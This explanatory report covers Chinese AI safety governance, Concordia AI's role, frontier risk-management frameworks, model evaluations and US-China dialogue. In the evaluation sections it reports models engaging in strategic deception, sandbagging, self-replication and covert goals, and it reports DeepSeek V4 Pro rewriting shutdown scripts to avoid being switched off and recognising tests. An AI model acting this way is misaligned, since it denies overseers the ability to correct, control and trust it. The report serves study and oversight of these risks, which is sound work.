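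Binding law has moved more slowly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reported that the government had announced a national AI law in June 2023 but did not make it a priority in its legislative plans for 2025. *AI Safety in China #23* reported that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. New binding rules arrived in April 2026, but they dealt with AI companions, and the final version strengthened the protection of children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

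The slow pace may be partly because some advisers don't consider the danger close. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk of losing control of highly general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. The 2023 judgement has held up fairly well. Officials now discuss frontier risks far more often, and in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned about both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. But these warnings have led to few new binding duties for developers.

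### Expert and public opinion

Some leading Chinese experts warned about advanced AI as early as 2016, but the 2023 edition found that such warnings were rare before 2023. By then, several experts had signed international open letters on the subject, and major Chinese conferences were discussing it. The edition also highlighted "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a Chinese idea similar to the precautionary principle in European policy.

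The 2024 edition added evidence that experts were giving the same warnings to the Party. Its two examples were Gao Wen and Zhu Song-Chun, who both co-wrote the alignment survey. Gao mentioned the possible "extinction of humanity" in articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department, and Zhu raised loss of control in a speech to delegates of the main national advisory body. Other experts supported setting aside a minimum share of companies' staff or funding for AI safety, with suggested minimums between 10% and 20%. Several influential policy advisers wrote about AI and biological risks for the first time.

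The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it quite unlikely that experts say such things mainly to impress foreigners, although its author thinks that some may speak up to be seen as farsighted. The articles in Party newspapers support the author's view, since foreign scientists are not their main readers.

It is much less clear how many experts agree. Concordia AI's 2024 review deliberately focused on experts who had expressed concern about frontier risks, and acknowledged that others thought differently. Such a selection can show that prominent people are worried, but not what share of the profession they represent. Concordia also counted conference forums on safety and governance. The World AI Conference in Shanghai had 15 out of 107 in 2024, up from 10 out of 133 in 2023. The Zhongguancun Forum had none in either year. Concordia hosted a safety forum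 at the Shanghai conference, so the count there partly reflects its own work.

The strongest official warning came after the July 2026 edition. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, wrote that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing AI development, and *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September the foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Chinese officials can evidently take the risk seriously without accepting the slowdown that some American AI leaders propose.

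The reports have little reliable evidence on public opinion. The 2023 edition relied on old, small or vaguely worded surveys, which weakly suggested that people expected more benefit than harm from AI. In one survey, members of the public and AI scholars thought highly general AI posed an existential risk but still wanted it developed. For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI found only one new poll, by the state-backed news outlet The Paper. 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to a loss of control, but the meaning of "loss of control" was unclear and more than two-thirds of respondents were under 35. Concordia AI warned readers to treat its conclusions about public opinion with caution, and its review of 2024 left the subject out.

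### Independence and political control

Concordia AI works in the field it reports on. In the 2024 edition, it discloses that it advises on policy in China and has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It says that no government or political group funds it, that none of the fees were related to the report, and that its findings are the result of objective analysis. It also argues that its work in China puts it in a unique position to understand the information.

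The fees may matter less than Concordia's other roles. It holds the post of deputy chief expert on a safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, which four government departments oversee. The 2024 edition describes this committee as the alliance's most active on frontier safety. Concordia also promotes international cooperation on AI, which is easier to defend if China takes the risks seriously. Tse gave the first edition to other participants at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. In 2026 Concordia staff and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Duan is not among its contributors.

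None of this shows that the findings are wrong, and several are unwelcome to the people Concordia works with. The 2024 edition calls companies' internal ethics practices "largely a black box" and describes the alliance's own safety benchmark as focused more on content and data security than on frontier risks. Concordia also publishes its database and selection rules, so outsiders can check the counts, though its choice of which experts and policies to emphasise is harder to check.

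Other critics object to how China defines safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one emerging elsewhere. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cites a July 2026 study by two other organisations, which found that political requirements had increasingly become part of China's technical standards for generative AI. On this view, the government may largely mean politically obedient AI when it calls for safe AI.

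Concordia acknowledges this side of the rules by including "core socialist values" in its account of the TC260 tests. The disagreement is mostly about what the rules are evidence of. Tse, for instance, cites regulators' removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products as evidence that China takes AI safety seriously. The removals show that regulators enforce their rules, but if the products broke rules about content or registration, removing them is weak evidence of concern about pathogens or loss of control.

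The same regulatory system could serve both purposes, as the 2023 edition suggested. A regulator that already questions a chatbot about politics before its release could also ask it how to make a pathogen. Regulators would need other tests to detect a model that answers well when questioned but pursues a different goal once in use.

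## Risk thresholds, Chinese developers' commitments and cooperation with the West, 2024 to 2026

Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release requires a threshold for acceptable risk. In its May 2024 report on China, Concordia AI found that Chinese developers often disclosed how they trained their models to be aligned, but published few tests for severe risks, such as helping users make biological weapons. Over the next two years, many of these companies promised to do more, and Duan led a Concordia project on what they should test for and when they should stop.

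### What developers promised

In the same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to publish their plans for staying below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, was the only signatory from mainland China. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. In a summit speech that Concordia AI published, Tse argued that because nobody could predict how AI would develop, countries urgently needed to agree on red lines.

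In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, do red teaming and be more open about safety, but not to set risk thresholds or stop at them. In a new version in July 2025, signatories also promised to improve their assessment of "risks related to the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is so broad that almost any test would fulfil the promise.

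Some companies have since done more than the wording requires. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Z.AI had shared more about how it assesses risks, although the reviewers thought companies' disclosures still neglected key kinds of risk. In August 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of the potential for misuse. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. DeepSeek then commissioned an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Both steps are clear advances on 2024, but most models from leading Chinese developers still have no published safety results.

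### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

The Chinese commitments did not specify what a threshold should look like. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI proposed an answer in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models. Duan led the project. The framework has six stages: a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds for them, analyses how close the model comes to each threshold, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, takes measures to reduce it, and assigns specific people responsibility for the whole process.

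The framework sets yellow lines below its red lines as early-warning indicators. *Towards AI-45° Law* had proposed the yellow line in December 2024. Under that proposal, developers would do only basic testing below the yellow line and apply stricter safeguards above it. With only a red line, a company might not discover the danger until it had crossed that line.

The developer looks at three things together to find out whether a model could cause a particular harm. The deployment environment is where people use the model and under what controls. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

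One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Suppose a company fears that its new chatbot could help someone produce a pathogen:

- The deployment environment is a public website, where anyone can open an account but the company can monitor use.
- The threat source is a person with a biology degree who wants to cause harm but has little laboratory experience.
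- The enabling capability is working out why an experiment failed, since this is where such a person would probably get stuck.

The company tests the model on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, and on LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. The model does about as well as trained biologists. The company can no longer dismiss the scenario, so it treats the yellow line as crossed. It checks users' identities, blocks some questions and answers, and watches for suspicious use. If further tests of the model showed that it could still guide this person to a working pathogen, the model would have crossed the red line and the company would suspend the release.

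The result depends on the setting as well as the model. A model that anyone could download for free would be more worrying than the same model restricted to the staff of a vaccine laboratory.

The hardest step is judging from a test score how much a model would help a real person. A model may answer questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little use to a novice whose experiment keeps failing. The benchmarks can show that a scenario deserves attention, but deciding where to draw the yellow line still requires judgement.

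### The first evaluations

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to 18 models, 13 of them open, from Chinese, American and European developers. Shanghai AI Lab published the results under its own name, and Concordia's documented contribution is the framework used in the tests. Duan is a co-author, but the author list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show how much he contributed.

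The paper sorts models into a green zone (routine deployment with monitoring), a yellow zone (stronger safeguards and controlled deployment) and a red zone (suspension of development or deployment).

| Risk | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solving hacking puzzles and carrying out attacks alone | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developers' aims while secretly pursuing another | All green |
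| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure, or doing badly in tests on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through conversation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, correcting laboratory procedures and refusing dangerous requests | Most possibly yellow |
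| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone |

No model crossed a red line. The biological and chemical result is the least certain, because the authors could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone and thought a firmer claim would need much more detailed study of the threats. Newer models had lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

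A February 2026 update by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), all at Shanghai AI Lab, covered 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Duan was not an author. The team re-examined five of the seven risks but not biology and chemistry, the biggest open question from the first round.

In the hacking puzzles, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that required long planning, and they seldom recovered from a first mistake. Deception was easy to cause by accident. A model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when flawed examples made up only 1 to 5% of its training data.

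The update also tested remedies. One training method reduced the effect of manipulation on models' opinions by up to 62%, but reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against unsafe shortcuts that some had picked up from their own stored memories.

### Concordia's risk monitoring

One-off tests quickly go out of date, so Concordia also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models over time. Its risk index weighs a model's dangerous abilities against its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the platform's early results, reports that the highest index reached by any model rose within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The index stayed low for the GPT and Claude families, while for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models it rose early and then fell.

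In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the rise.

Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it less dangerous than the best open and proprietary models in all five areas tested. The model can help people find and exploit software flaws but cannot by itself carry out a complete attack on a live target. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and may help users correct laboratory work, which is the ability discussed in the pathogen example.

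The model's safeguards were weaker than its moderate abilities might suggest. When testers adapted their attacks to its defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the risk. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12% with them.

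The shutdown figures may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use, because it often recognised this kind of test as a test. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but the two sides had fixed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not change the findings. Concordia's testers could use the model only through its programming interface, so they could not study its internal workings. The five authors include Tse but not Duan.

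### Models that anyone can download

An attacker who downloads a model's weights can run it without its external guardrails. The safeguards built into the model may not last either, as Duan and co-authors found for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

This is a problem for the framework's yellow zone, where most measures, such as identity checks and filters, require the developer to control access. Tse and colleagues therefore adapted the second version of the framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia had released in July 2026, to open-weight models. They advise developers to set lower thresholds for these models and to judge a model by the most harmful version that a well-resourced attacker could make from it. To find out how harmful that version could be, they advise developers to retrain the model for harmful purposes themselves before release.

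They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. The defence is incomplete, since a user can still look up the missing information and give it to the model. For models in the yellow zone, they recommend a staged or restricted release. A developer that discovers a red-zone danger after publishing the weights cannot recall them.

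The new framework also accounts for society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a model with dangerous biological knowledge poses less of a threat if companies that make DNA to order screen every request. So the same model could be acceptable in one society but not in another. But people everywhere can download published weights, and the framework does not specify whose resilience should count. A developer that considers only its own country's resilience could easily overestimate how safe its model is.

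Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

### When AI systems develop AI

Some of the greatest risks from AI may arise before a company releases a system. At an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it could do these things.

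In April 2025, Duan and other Chinese and Western researchers published *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which deals with the rule about self-improvement. The rule depends on human approval, but the scientists had not explained what would make approval meaningful. An engineer might understand little of a training run that AI agents had designed, programmed and checked, and still approve it.

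Duan and co-authors set their threshold at the point where AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. From then on, they want developers to adopt at least four safeguards:

- Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when agents do most of the work. Otherwise they could not notice when an agent makes a serious mistake or undermines a test.
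- They should be able to detect agents that badly misuse the company's computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs or researching weapons.
- They should quickly tell their own governments about potentially catastrophic risks, because rapid progress could leave officials little time to react.
- They should protect critical software against theft by insiders and outsiders, since a thief could continue the same rapid development without the safeguards.

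These demands are modest, as the title indicates. None requires a company to open its laboratory to a rival country, which probably made it easier for researchers from both sides to agree. The word "significantly" is the weak point, because each developer could decide for itself that it had not yet reached the threshold.

Chinese officials have since taken up the underlying concern. TC260 warned in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI was beginning to improve itself and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control. The document also includes a framework for managing the risks of agents.

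### Talks between China and the West

For its May 2024 report, Concordia counted eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West, only two of which dealt with frontier safety. (Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts.) The scientists' dialogues continued, and in 2025 participants signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that again called for red lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

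Talks between the governments have been less steady. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the first official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, made no meaningful progress because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* gives the meeting more credit, linking it to an agreement later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

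During that gap, China set up an organisation that it describes as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment dates the organisation's launch to February 2025.

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement gave no details. Concordia AI collected the views of Chinese experts. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested narrower work, such as exchanges on how to test models and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Xiao warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supported sharing incident reports and test methods, but said China would not accept rules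 that the United States set alone.

Such proposals are close to the research topics Duan offers MATS fellows at the Safe AI Forum. Beyond these topics and the papers he has signed, his own views on the official talks are not documented, and the proposals of Tse and Concordia should not be taken as his.

The case for cooperation is that China and the United States are each exposed to the other's mistakes. Criminals could use a Chinese model against American targets, or an American model against Chinese ones, and both countries would suffer from a pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system. The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* describes these as shared dangers despite the rivalry. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, wants companies and researchers in the two countries to share safety information directly.

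Many American analysts doubt that the governments can cooperate on AI safety. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expected that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The Geneva meeting supports part of this view, since the Chinese side used a meeting about safety to discuss chips. But it also suggests a problem with the recommendation, because tighter controls would give Chinese negotiators even more reason to raise chips again.

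Both sides have been reluctant at times. A participant in the Biden administration's efforts, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recalled that China was at first unreceptive to the subject. Beijing later changed its mind, partly because it saw little downside to talking. The Trump administration then began by dismissing AI safety entirely. An agreement that depends on the mood of two leaders could end quickly.

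Even a lasting agreement would need people to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and act on the results.

Checking compliance would be easiest for open-weight models, because American researchers can download and test a Chinese model. They cannot do this with models that a company keeps for its own research, and Duan and co-authors expected some of the most serious risks to come from such models. To check those, each government would have to either negotiate a right to inspect them or rely on what the other country's companies chose to report.
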